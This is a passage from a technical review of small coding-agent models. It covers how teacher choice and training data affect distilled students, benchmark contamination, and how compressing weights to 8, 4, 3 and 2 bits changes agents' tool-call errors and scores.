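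Training data can matter more than size at this scale. The 4B model easily beat *SWE-Next*'s 7B student, which came from an older generation of Qwen models. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained much smaller models from scratch, using only records of coding agents at work. A model with 905 million parameters solved 34 of 91 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and one with 22.8 million solved 3 (neither parameter count includes the vocabulary embeddings). These results aren't directly comparable with scores on all 500 tasks, but they suggest that a coding agent needs much less general knowledge than one might expect.

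### Does a stronger teacher make a better student?

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-Coder-30B student with three different teachers. One model inserts bugs into working projects, and the student and teacher each make four attempts to repair them. If the student fails every time and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student learns from the teacher's solution. The student then trains by reinforcement learning on tasks it sometimes solves but the teacher solves more often.

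The student scored 27.7% on SWE-bench Pro before training. After two rounds, the results were:

| Teacher | Teacher's score on Pro | Student's score on Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.8-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.2% | 31.1% |

The strongest teacher produced the lowest-scoring student, but the three results are too close to rank, since the first result varied by about 1.1 points between runs. Still, the teacher's 13-point advantage produced no visible benefit for the student. Liang, Huang and colleagues suggest that the content or format of DeepSeek's solutions may have suited the student less well.

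Another possible reason is that the student trained on very few of its teacher's solutions. In one round with the default teacher, it trained on only 20, plus 16 older examples. A better teacher might matter more with thousands of trajectories. The two teachers in *From Patches to Trajectories* had more influence on their students, but neither produced a consistently better student. GLM-5 solved more of the training tasks than Qwen3-Coder-480B, but its 32B student did better only on SWE-bench Lite (38.6% against 36.0%) and slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified (49.0% against 50.4%).

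*SWE-Next* offers some evidence on the other side. Its 7B student beat one trained on an older dataset by 3 points, but it had also learned from newer teachers. When Liang, Lyu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher for both datasets, with 400 trajectories each, the students scored 8.2% and 7.8%, a difference of two problems. They conclude that their tasks, not their teachers, explain the original lead, but such a small difference is hardly enough to rule out the teachers.

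### Contamination and training for the test

Memorized details can raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified. The hidden tests for one Django task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI's other evidence of memorization also comes from closed models, so it doesn't show how much small open models remember.

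*SWE-Next* and *SWE-growth* both kept benchmark projects out of their training data, so their student models are unlikely to have learned the answers during distillation. The base models could still have been trained on the same public code earlier. This affects transferred gain less than a raw score, because whatever the base model had memorized counts both before and after distillation.

In Ahmad and colleagues' scores, the large model lost proportionally less than the small ones when moving from Verified to Pro. Qwen3.5-122B kept 74% of its Verified score, the distilled student 60% and its base model 55%. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization on Pro, so if memorization mainly helped large models, they should have lost more than small ones. But Pro is also harder, and harder tasks tend to hurt weak models more, so this comparison doesn't settle which models' scores contamination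 inflates.

Training for one kind of task is a separate problem, because it can legitimately raise a score without improving the model much at anything else. Liang, Huang and colleagues also tried ordinary distillation with solutions to about 6,800 repair tasks. The student improved from 27.7% to 30.8% on SWE-bench Pro but slipped from 11.0% to 9.8% on TerminalBench, which tests broader command-line work. The drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the repair skills carried over. Their own method did better, reaching 17.2% on TerminalBench. When they expanded it from 101 to 1,000 source tasks, the best score on Pro rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, while the TerminalBench score fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

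Students can even specialize in the harness they were trained in. In experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, students trained in either OpenHands or SWE-agent lost 0.7 to 4.6 points when they were tested in the other.

### The newest small coding models

Models that large developers released in 2026 score far higher than these students. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B in April and Qwen3.8-27B in August. The table uses scores published by Alibaba Cloud for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-27B and the Gemma models. Scores for the other two models come from the Qwen model card.

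| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | – | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.0% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 17.4% | 13.8% |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses about as many parameters per token as the best student from Open-SWE-Traces, yet it scores about 12 points higher on both tests. A model of this size can hold much more coding ability than the student got from its teachers. Qwen3.6-27B also scores slightly higher than Alibaba's own 397B model from February. These scores don't show how the Qwen3.6 models gained their ability, because developers may combine distillation with a lot of other training.

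Ten-point differences between sources are not unusual, though. Liang, Huang and colleagues measured Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 38.5% on SWE-bench Pro, 11 points below Alibaba's figure. Developers' scores for competitors' models deserve particular caution. The 26B Gemma model was the best open-weight model on AgentFloor's tool-use tasks, but Alibaba reports that it solves only 17.4% of SWE-bench Verified. It may be much worse at coding than at using tools, or it may have worked badly with Alibaba's harness.

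Small models' measured progress also depends on the test. From Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B, the score rose by about 8 points on SWE-bench Pro, but from 13.3% to 42.2% on DeepSWE, another test of coding agents. According to Qwen, the newer model beats Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, on SWE-bench Pro (61.7% against 53.4%). It is behind Opus on command-line work (73.0% against 78.2%) and on generating whole repositories (42.3% against 47.6%). A buyer who looked only at SWE-bench Pro would wrongly conclude that the Qwen model is the better programmer overall.

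Faisal (2026), in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*, reports that a 26B model released on 20 November beats Qwen3.8-27B on coding tests, according to its developer, and runs on a Mac with 32 GB of memory. It wouldn't fit in that memory at 16 bits per weight, so it must be quantized to run there.

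## How far can an agent's weights be compressed before it fails?

Recent models of about 9B parameters or more usually keep most of their agentic ability with 4-bit weights, but they can't be compressed much further. In a study that reduced three agents from 8 bits to 2 in steps, all three worked about as well at 3 bits as at 8 but failed almost completely at 2. Very small models start losing ability at higher precision, and rounding a model's intermediate results as well as its weights does more damage than rounding the weights alone.

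### How the methods choose what to round

Plain rounding treats every weight alike. GPTQ, AWQ and the k-quants in GGUF files each improve on it in a different way.

GPTQ runs a small sample of text through the model and tries to keep each layer's output close to the original, as Kim, Ewer and colleagues explain in *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025). After rounding some weights, it adjusts those it hasn't rounded yet to compensate. Suppose two inputs to a layer are nearly always equal. If rounding lowers the first input's weight by 0.03, GPTQ can raise the second's by about 0.03 before rounding it, and the two changes largely cancel.

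AWQ also uses sample text, but it does so to find which inputs tend to be large, because errors in the weights that multiply those inputs matter most. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the inputs down to match. With a rounding step of 0.10, a weight of 0.234 normally becomes 0.20. If AWQ first doubles the weight to 0.468, the result rounds to 0.50, which is equivalent to 0.25 once the input is halved. The error falls from 0.034 to 0.016.

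Standard k-quants need no sample text. The software searches for the scale that best fits each small block of weights and stores the more sensitive parts of the model with more bits.

None of these methods can avoid the shortage of values at very low precision. With evenly spaced values centred on zero, the numbers are:

| Bits | Available values | Step, as a share of the block's largest weight | Weights that round to zero |
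|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.8% | Below 0.4% of the largest |
| 4 | 16 | 14% | Below 7% |
| 3 | 8 | 33% | Below 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | Below 50% |

Most weights in a block are much smaller than the largest one, so simple 2-bit rounding would round most of them to zero. Real 2-bit formats do better by shifting the four available values to fit each block, but each weight must still take one of those four values.

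### What 4-bit weights cost

Dong and colleagues ran the first broad test of compressed agents in May 2025. Their benchmark, ACBench, covers 12 tasks and 15 models. They compressed the models mainly with GPTQ and AWQ. Four-bit weights lowered scores by 1% to 3% on tool use and generating workflows, but by 10% to 15% on realistic applications such as text adventures, simulated science experiments and multi-step tool tasks.

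The same damage from compression may explain both results. The tool-use test mostly scores separate steps, while the applications need many steps in a row. If an agent becomes 1% less reliable at each step, its success rate falls by about 10% over 10 steps and 14% over 15. Dong and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They did find that compression hurt models more when they had to answer in JSON, the usual format for tool calls, than in plain text.

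The loss from compression varied greatly with model size, which the averages don't show. On two of the workflow tasks, Qwen2.5-3B lost up to 50% of its score at 4 bits, while Qwen2.5-32B lost nothing and sometimes improved slightly. All of these models are now old, and Qwen alone has released several generations since Qwen2.5.

Newer models have mostly tolerated compression well. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit weights in ten combinations of model and task on τ²-bench, with about 456 runs of each version. They used Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models with 9B to 35B parameters. No score changed significantly, although the benchmark lets agents retry after errors, which can hide some of the damage.

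*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique et al., 2026) found no significant loss in four coding agents either, but its test could easily have missed one. Even the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved only 13.9% of the easy and medium programming-contest problems. Its score fell to 10.7% when quantized with AWQ and 11.0% with GPTQ. A drop of about three points out of 14 would matter to a user if it were real.

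Quantized agents can also gain from being faster. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compared five quantized models with their 16-bit originals on security tasks. Four solved the same number of runs as their originals or differed by one. The fifth, an 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, solved four more, and in two of those the original would have run out of time.

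### The collapse between 3 and 2 bits

In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three Polish language models at six precisions on 67 tasks that use five tools in a simulated weather service. An agent might have to find a city near another one, fetch its forecast, convert two temperatures to Fahrenheit and average them. The requests are in Polish, but the tool and argument names are in English.

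Bielik-11B is the parent of Bielik-Minitron-7B, whose developers pruned the parent from 11.0B to 7.4B parameters and then distilled from it. PLLuM-8B comes from a different family. The table shows the share of tasks each model passed:

| Format | Bielik-11B | Bielik-Minitron-7B | PLLuM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 80.6% | 44.8% | 19.4% |
| Q6_K | 83.6% | 46.3% | 17.9% |
| Q5_K_M | 74.6% | 52.2% | 10.4% |
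| Q4_K_M | 53.7% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| Q3_K_M | 71.6% | 46.3% | 22.4% |
| Q2_K | 4.5% | 14.9% | 1.5% |

All three collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, and each drop is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). In 37 of its 64 failures at 2 bits, the 11B model answered immediately without calling any tools, usually with invented weather. Fifteen of those answers repeated 7.5°C, the temperature from an example sentence in the instructions.

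The smaller differences are much less reliable. Bielik-11B's dip at 4 bits isn't significant after correction for repeated tasks and multiple comparisons. The table comes from one run per model and format, without random sampling. When Prejzner turned sampling on and ran the 11B model three times at 8 bits, it passed 8, 49 and 48 of the 67 tasks. At 3 bits it passed 13, 43 and 51. The scores varied far more between runs than between 8 and 3 bits.

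#### Pruning and distillation against quantization

Because the two Bielik models are parent and child, the table allows a rare direct comparison between the loss from parent to child and the loss from quantization. At 8 bits, the child scored 36 points below its parent, retaining 56% of the parent's score. Reducing the parent from 8 bits to 3 lowered its score by only 9 points, and the child's score did not fall over the same range.

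Quantization beats pruning by just as wide a margin when both save the same amount of memory. Pruning removed about a third of the parent's weights and lowered the score by 36 points. Going from Q8_0 to Q5_K_M also shrinks the parent's file by about a third, but it lowered the score by only 6 points.

Formatting errors caused part of the child's loss. In longer chains, it often wrote a tool's name where the harness required "call_tool", so the call never ran. Letting the harness repair malformed calls raised the child's 8-bit score to 56.7% and left the parent's unchanged, narrowing the gap to 24 points. The child also had its own training after distillation, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to pruning and distillation alone.

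The order reversed at 2 bits, where the child scored higher. Neither model was usable by then.

#### How a scoring fault moved the collapse

Prejzner first located the collapse between 4 and 3 bits (p = 0.02), one step too high, because of a fault in an earlier version of the benchmark. Some of the correct answers had awkward decimals, such as 7.76. If a model rounded an intermediate result to one decimal place, its final answer came out slightly different, and the checker, which required an exact match, marked it wrong. This fault affected 14 of the 96 arithmetic failures in the first full run.

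Prejzner then rebuilt the tasks so that rounding in intermediate steps did not change the answer, and the difference between 4-bit and 3-bit models was no longer significant. The first result was therefore not a good reason to rule out 3-bit models.

In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) tested 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models on 20 order-management tasks in which tools temporarily failed. Which version did better could depend on the scoring or the prompt. With one prompt, 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B led the 4-bit version by 28 points, but the 8-bit version often submitted unfinished calculations such as "200.0 * 0.5", which the harness evaluated. When Hu rescored the same runs and rejected such answers, the 4-bit version led by 15 points. 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B was 33 points ahead of its 4-bit version with one prompt and 28 points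 behind with another.

#### Is the limit always between 3 and 2 bits?

Prejzner attributes where the collapse occurs to the k-quant format, because three quite different models failed at the same point. This explanation is plausible for models of 7B to 11B parameters, the only sizes in the study, but smaller models seem to fail with less compression. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested models of 0.6B and 1.7B parameters on multiple-choice questions. At 3 bits, even with two to four passes over each question, they scored 23 to 41 points below versions with 6 or more bits.

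The limit also depends on when the rounding happens. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a 2B model trained from the start with only three possible values per weight, or about 1.58 bits. It scored 58.4% on school mathematics problems and its weights took up 0.4 GB, compared with 56.8% and 2.6 GB for a 16-bit Qwen2.5 model with 1.5B parameters. The model wasn't tested as an agent, but its score shows that the collapse comes from rounding a finished model, not simply from having so few values.

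### Which tasks need more precision?

*QuantClaw* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models on 104 tasks of 24 types in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent system. Each model ran at its usual precision and in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. In NVFP4, performance fell most on writing code, working in a terminal, checking compliance with rules and making safety-critical decisions. It hardly fell, and sometimes improved, on research, reading comprehension, information retrieval and analysis. It changed little on rewriting and content generation.

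This pattern makes sense because one wrong character can break a command, while a summary can be worded differently and still be correct. It is also consistent with the small drop for Mehboob and colleagues' largest coding agent. But 104 tasks across 24 types is only about four per type, so the ranking of individual types is uncertain.

The overall losses were small:

| Model | Usual precision | 4 bits | Relative change |
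|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.427 | 0.411 | −3.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 0.637 | 0.603 | −5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.669 | 0.655 | −2.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (229B) | 0.676 | 0.682 | +0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.705 | 0.694 | −1.6% |
| GLM-5 (744B, usually 8 bits) | 0.713 | 0.723 | +1.4% |

Among models that fit on a home computer, size alone is a poor guide to how well a model tolerates quantization. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate it better, and the three largest did lose less than the three smallest, but the 30B model lost more than the 9B one.

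The QuantClaw software identifies the type of each request and sends it to a version of the model with suitable precision. On one benchmark, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 81.3 at 16 bits, 78.7 at 4 bits and 84.1 with this routing. On a newer version of that benchmark, routing only matched the 16-bit score, so the improvement over full precision may be luck. The method suits a provider better than someone with one graphics card, because it keeps several versions of the model available. A user with room for the 16-bit version doesn't need the 4-bit one to save memory.

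### Does 8-bit quantization hurt agents?

*Towards Efficient Agents* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.7% with 8-bit integers, whereas most studies find almost no loss in performance at 8 bits. The model generated text 45% faster, but the agent made 3.5 times as many retries because it more often got calculations or the format of its tool calls wrong. Error recovery rose from 5 to 55 seconds per task, and total time rose from 50 to 85 seconds.

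The disagreement may arise because "8-bit" can refer to different parts of the model. Some methods round only the weights, while others also round the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. Activations often include a few very large values, which widen the rounding step just as outlying weights do. This affects integer formats more because their steps are all the same size, while floating-point formats such as FP8 have finer steps near zero.

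*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes a study by Kurtic and colleagues that made more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. The table sets its results beside the agent studies:

| Source | What had 8 bits | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Integers, probably for weights and activations | HLE | 88.2% → 61.7% |
| Kurtic and colleagues | Integers for weights and activations | Academic and practical tests, not agents | 1% to 3% loss |
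| Kurtic and colleagues | FP8 for weights and activations | The same | No measurable loss |
| *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* | FP8 for weights and activations | Security tasks for agents | No loss in three models |
| Jang and colleagues | FP8 for weights only | Customer service for agents | No significant loss |

Rounding activations can't be the whole explanation, since Kurtic and colleagues also used integers for both weights and activations and lost at most 3%. The other two agent studies found no loss with FP8, so agents may not be more sensitive than models that answer single questions. Hidden retries don't explain the difference either, because Jang and colleagues counted failed tool calls separately and found no significant increase at 8 bits.

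Lin and colleagues give too little detail about the model, the method and the test. They don't name the model or the exact method in their table or their discussion of it, and they mention 8-bit weights and activations only as an example of low-bit quantization. The 88% score on HLE is also odd. HLE normally stands for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions, and no model came near that score on the full exam in 2025. Either Lin and colleagues used an easier selection of questions, or they counted something other than a correct answer as "success".

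Their result is therefore weak evidence against 8-bit weights. It may still be a fair warning about one badly chosen method, particularly with a small model and a harness that requires exact formats.

The evidence that rounding activations hurts agents is better at 4 bits. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rounded both weights and activations to 4-bit NVFP4 in *Mix-Quant*. Qwen3.5-9B's average on three agent benchmarks fell from 77.3 to 70.4, and its score on τ²-bench alone fell from 86.7 to 76.3. Jang and colleagues tested the same model on the telecoms part of τ²-bench with only its weights at 4 bits, and its score rose from 91.6% to 95.2%, a change that could be due to chance. The two tests aren't identical, but the difference between their results is large.

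Lu and colleagues also tested whether rounding to 4 bits does more damage when the model is processing the prompt or generating the reply. They expected generation to be more sensitive because one wrong token affects everything after it. For Gemma 4 26B, the average score over five benchmarks was 63.8 at 16 bits, 60.2 with only prompt processing at 4 bits, 59.9 with only generation at 4 bits, and 53.3 with both at 4 bits. The two phases were about equally sensitive in this model, and rounding both lowered the score by more than the two separate losses combined.

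8-bit weights are probably fine for local users. Anyone who also rounds activations should first test the agent on real tasks, and measure how long it takes to finish a task as well as how fast it generates text.

### A larger model at 4 bits or a smaller one at 16?

A 4-bit model can have nearly four times as many parameters as a 16-bit model in the same memory. In the available agent tests, the larger model usually wins. The memory sizes below are estimates for the weights alone:

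| Larger model, fewer bits | Smaller model, more bits | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 4 bits, 20 GB: **0.655** | Qwen3.5-9B at 16 bits, 18 GB: 0.427 | OpenClaw tasks |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 4 bits, 19 GB: **10.7–11.0%** | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at 16 bits, 15 GB: 7.8% | Contest programming |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B at 4 bits, 9 GB: **9.3–9.9%** | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at 16 bits, 15 GB: 7.8% | Contest programming |
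| Bielik-11B at Q3, 5 GB: **71.6%** | Bielik-Minitron-7B at Q5, 5 GB: 52.2% | Polish tool use |
| Bielik-11B at Q2, 4 GB: 4.5% | Bielik-Minitron-7B at Q4, 4 GB: **50.7%** | Polish tool use |

The first row is the most useful for someone choosing a model now, and its margin is far too large to be explained by 4-bit rounding. With only 3 billion active parameters, the 35B model should also generate text quickly. The programming results are weaker evidence because Mehboob and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between model sizes were statistically significant. Still, the 14B model did at least as well as the 7B one with little more than half the memory. The last row shows that the larger model loses its advantage when compressed below 3 bits.

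Mathematics is the main exception. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and found that the 8B model with 8-bit weights (8.9 GB) consistently beat the 14B model with 4-bit weights (9.3 GB). The 32B model at 4 bits used more memory than either the 14B model at 8 bits or the 8B model at 16 bits, but did worse than both. On a test of scientific knowledge, 4-bit weights were generally the better use of memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that calculation depends on the precision of the weights, while knowledge depends more on their number.

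*Tetra* (2026) found a similar split with a more elaborate format of about 2.7 bits per parameter. An 8B model in this format beat a 4B model that took up about the same amount of memory on a test of general knowledge, but not clearly on school mathematics. None of these tests involved agents, and an agent can do much of its arithmetic with a Python interpreter. Mathematics scores may therefore overstate how much 4-bit weights harm an agent that has an interpreter.

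Dong and colleagues found that, within the memory a 1.5B to 3B model needs at 16 bits, the 16-bit model generally did better than a larger quantized one. Larger quantized models began to do better at around the memory of a 7B model.

Storing a model's weights at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need with almost no loss in performance, so the realistic choice is usually between a large 4-bit model and a medium-sized 8-bit one. Agent studies have hardly tested that choice.

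## What goes wrong in a quantized agent whose score has not changed?

A quantized agent can make many more mistakes and still finish almost as many tasks, because benchmarks usually score the outcome and let the agent try again after an error. It can also reach a similar score by a different route. Neither effect occurs in every case. In the most detailed study, 4-bit weights significantly increased errors in only two of ten cases, but in one of those the increase was large.

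### More failed calls, almost the same score

In the τ²-bench experiment by Jang and colleagues, no score changed significantly at 4 bits, but the logs of individual tool calls look less reassuring. Each agent attempted each of 114 tasks four times at each precision (16, 8 and 4 bits), for 456 episodes per precision. The model that played the customer always ran at 16 bits.

The worst case was Gemma 4 31B on the telecoms tasks, where the agent and the customer have different tools. The agent can look up an account or enable roaming, but only the customer can run a speed test or check the phone's status bar. The agent often called the customer's tools itself instead of asking the customer to use them, and the harness reported that the tool didn't exist.

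| Gemma 4 31B, telecoms | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Share of calls to tools outside the agent's list | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Number of such calls | 649 | 1,646 |
| Failed calls per episode | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Episodes that used up the error allowance | 5 | 46 |

At 8 bits the share was 17.0%, so the damage appeared only between 8 and 4 bits.

The other significant increase was in Qwen3.5-27B, also in telecoms, where the share rose only from 0.26% to 1.21%. The remaining eight cases showed no significant change. The Qwen3.6 models made almost no calls of this kind at any precision. A flat score can therefore hide serious damage, but these results give little reason to think it usually does.

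### How the error allowance hides the damage

τ²-bench ends an episode after ten failed tool calls. In one task, a customer who is travelling abroad can't send picture messages. Both versions of Gemma noticed that the phone was on a slow 2G network and told the customer which setting to change. The 16-bit agent then asked the customer to test the messaging app, and finished without a single failed call. The 4-bit agent had already tried to run that test itself four times. Later it called another of the customer's tools six times, which used up its allowance and ended the episode with a score of zero.

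The number of episodes with at least five failed calls rose from 51 to 173, but only 46 reached the limit, so the agent often had a chance to recover. Both versions recovered 55% of the time after at least one failed call.

Jang and colleagues used the logs to calculate what a stricter benchmark would have reported. For an allowance of K errors,

S(K) = the share of episodes that succeeded with at most K failed calls.

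| Allowance K | Lead of the 16-bit agent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 16.7 points |

Cutting the allowance from ten to two lowers the 16-bit agent's score by about 10 points and the 4-bit agent's by about 25. In the other nine cases, the gap never widened by more than 0.2 points. We would expect these results if the allowance were hiding damage from quantization, but only one case had enough extra errors to reveal any.

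The error allowance can't be the whole explanation. All 46 episodes in which the 4-bit agent used up its allowed errors scored zero, yet its overall score fell by just 1.3 points, so it must have been going to fail many of those tasks anyway. The stricter scores are also projections from existing runs, and a new run with a limit of two errors would be a better test.

The equal recovery rates may not hold for other agents either. In Hu's experiment with temporary tool failures, a 3-bit Llama model never recovered under one of the five prompts. In 31 of its 32 failed runs, it reported the temporary fault as permanent. It recovered more than 60% of the time under three of the other prompts. The two experiments also call for opposite behaviour, since repeating the same call fixes a temporary failure but cannot fix a call to a tool the agent doesn't have.

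### The same mistakes, more often

Quantization added almost no new kinds of mistake. Only three of the 4-bit agent's 1,646 bad calls (0.18%) named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never wrongly called. The wrongly called tools also ranked in roughly the same order of frequency for both agents, with a correlation of 0.97.

The 0.18% is less striking than it sounds, because 23 of the 24 wrong names were real tools on the customer's side, which are a limited set. The 16-bit agent's 649 mistakes already included most of the names that were likely to come up. The correlation is better evidence, because the 4-bit agent could have favoured quite different names from the same list.

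At 4 bits, the rate of these mistakes rose by about 17.6 points per task, whether the 16-bit agent had made many of them on that task or few. The agent can therefore still make these mistakes at 4 bits on a task it completed cleanly at 16.

Many of the extra mistakes were also repeats. The 46 episodes that hit the limit account for at least 460 of the 1,646 bad calls and roughly 40% of the increase over the 16-bit agent. In one of them, the agent made the same impossible call ten times in a row. This may be self-conditioning, where one bad choice leads to several of the counted errors.

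### Why would rounding repeat old mistakes?

Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding changes only choices that were already close. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If the software doesn't sample at random, it picks the token with the highest one. Let z_c be the logit of the correct token and z_w that of its strongest rival. The margin is

m = z_c − z_w,

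and the model is right when m is positive. Rounding the weights shifts the logits slightly, which changes the margin to

m′ = m + η,

where η is an error that averages about zero.

If η is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a choice with a margin of 4 will almost never flip, but one with a margin of 0.2 has about a 34% chance of flipping. When a choice flips, the new choice will usually be the one that previously ranked second. For Gemma, that might be a customer's tool that the 16-bit agent also called occasionally. Quantization would then make old mistakes more common and introduce few new ones.

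This account omits wrong choices that η could correct. If η is as likely to help as to hurt, a choice that was wrong by 0.2 has the same 34% chance of becoming right. Errors increase overall only if the model has more narrow successes than narrow failures. Jang and colleagues write that the damage is greatest at margins near zero, but with symmetric noise their formula gives no change in the error rate at exactly zero and the largest increase at a small positive margin.

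That may be why a model's original error rate is an unreliable guide to how much quantization will raise it. Gemma 4 26B made 19.3% of its telecoms calls to tools outside its list, almost the same as the 31B model, but at 4 bits its rate rose only to 23.1%, not a significant change. It may have had fewer correct calls that were close enough for quantization to flip. Nobody can check this, because the logs don't include the logits.

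#### Evidence from measured margins

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared 16-bit models with quantized versions on seven standard tests. Accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On a multiple-choice test, answers switched more often when the two best options had similar probabilities. Wrong answers tended to have a smaller gap between those probabilities and changed more often, which let the gains roughly cancel the losses.

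Even two 16-bit formats can make the same model produce different text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave a 1.1B model 100 mathematics problems in each format, and 59 of the answers diverged. The median margin was about 0.00001 where they diverged and 5.9 at comparable points where they didn't. One changed token often altered the rest of the answer. This supports the mechanism, but 4-bit rounding is far coarser and could change the chosen token at much wider margins.

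*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) found that a 3-bit model differed most from its 16-bit original where the original was uncertain, with a correlation of 0.92. Even before quantization, the 1.5B model sometimes reached the right answer and then abandoned it for a wrong one. On 500 mathematics problems, quantization increased these errors from 19 to 139 and the model's other errors from 53 to 126.

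The strongest contrary evidence comes from *ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied reasoning models with weights, activations and KV cache (the model's stored results for earlier text) all at 4 bits. Letting a 16-bit model make the confident token choices recovered much of the lost accuracy, but letting it make the uncertain ones recovered little. At confident steps, rounding rarely changed the top token, but it made the alternatives more probable, so random sampling picked a wrong digit or operator more often.

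The two results can both be right. Gemma always output its top-ranked token and had only its weights rounded, so the main risk was at steps where the top tokens had nearly equal probabilities. An agent that samples its output, or that also rounds activations and the KV cache, can fail even at steps where the original model gave one token a high probability.

### What the repair prompt fixed

In another experiment, the harness checked each call before running it. If the agent named a tool it didn't have, the harness returned an error and prompted it for a corrected call, up to three times.

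With the repair prompt, 4-bit Gemma 4 31B made 82 bad calls, down from 1,646, and no episode used up its allowed errors. The average conversation fell from 17.9 turns to 15.9. The score rose from 65.4% to 71.3%, above the 66.7% that the 16-bit agent reached without the prompt.

The higher score is less certain than the fall in errors. Jang and colleagues tested the prompt on five telecoms models at three precisions, and this increase was the only significant improvement among the 15 comparisons (p = 0.017). With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. The score for 4-bit Gemma 4 26B fell by 4.2 points, though that could also be due to chance.

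It's also unclear how much the model itself improved. The harness caught bad calls before they counted as errors, and the logs omit the text of the rejected attempts. The 82 bad calls are the ones that got through, so the model may still have produced many more. This hardly matters to a user as long as the check is quick. Constrained decoding could block the names of tools the agent doesn't have, but the agent could still choose the wrong tool from the ones it has.

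### Coding agents that take a different route

A quantized coding agent can also change how it works without a significant change in accuracy. Mehboob and colleagues gave their agents a Python interpreter and a budget of five tool calls, and ran them three times on 115 programming-contest problems. The table shows how many of its 345 attempts Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved:

| | 16 bits | 4 bits, AWQ | 4 bits, GPTQ |
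|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first try, without running code | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Solved after running code at least once | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 27 | 25 | 23 |

The experiment doesn't show whether the 4-bit model could still write a correct program without help. The instructions told the agent always to test its code, and the AWQ version tried to do so in 83% of attempts, up from 70%. The second row includes programs that were already correct when the agent first tested them. The quantized model may have needed the feedback, or it may just have followed the instructions more often. The difference would matter to someone who runs the model without an interpreter.

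In contrast, Devstral Small, a 24B coding model, tried to use the interpreter less often after quantization, falling from 42% of attempts to 27% with AWQ and 21% with GPTQ. Most of its calls were malformed even at 16 bits. Its failures also shifted from crashes towards timeouts and wrong answers, and users are less likely to notice a wrong answer than a crash.

All of these results rest on few successes, with accuracy as low as 4.6% even after excluding the benchmark's hard problems, which no model solved. The 32B model's drop with AWQ is also borderline. The 16-bit version succeeded on 16 attempts where the AWQ version failed, and the reverse happened five times. That gives p = 0.027 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.21 after it. Treating the three runs of each problem as one unit gives p = 0.051.

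### What to measure

Anyone who compares a quantized agent with its original should report not only the score but also the share of tool calls that fail, by type of error, and the success rate under a small error allowance. Jang and colleagues recommend both, and benchmarks usually have the necessary logs already. The allowance should match the real system. For example, if a company's software hands the customer to a human after two failed calls, S(2) is more useful than S(10).

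Sorting errors by type shows what needs fixing, which a single failure rate would hide. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) sorts tool-call failures into 12 categories and finds that small models' main problem was starting a tool call, ahead of choosing its parameters or interpreting its output. For coding agents, it also helps to record how many solutions came after the agent ran its code.

To compare how often two versions of a model recover from tool failures, both must be scored on the same tasks. With one prompt, Hu found that 4-bit Llama's recovery rate was 17.5 points higher than the 8-bit version's. But each version was scored only on the tasks it could complete when nothing went wrong, which was 19 tasks for the 8-bit version and 10 for the 4-bit one. On the nine tasks that both could complete, they recovered equally often.

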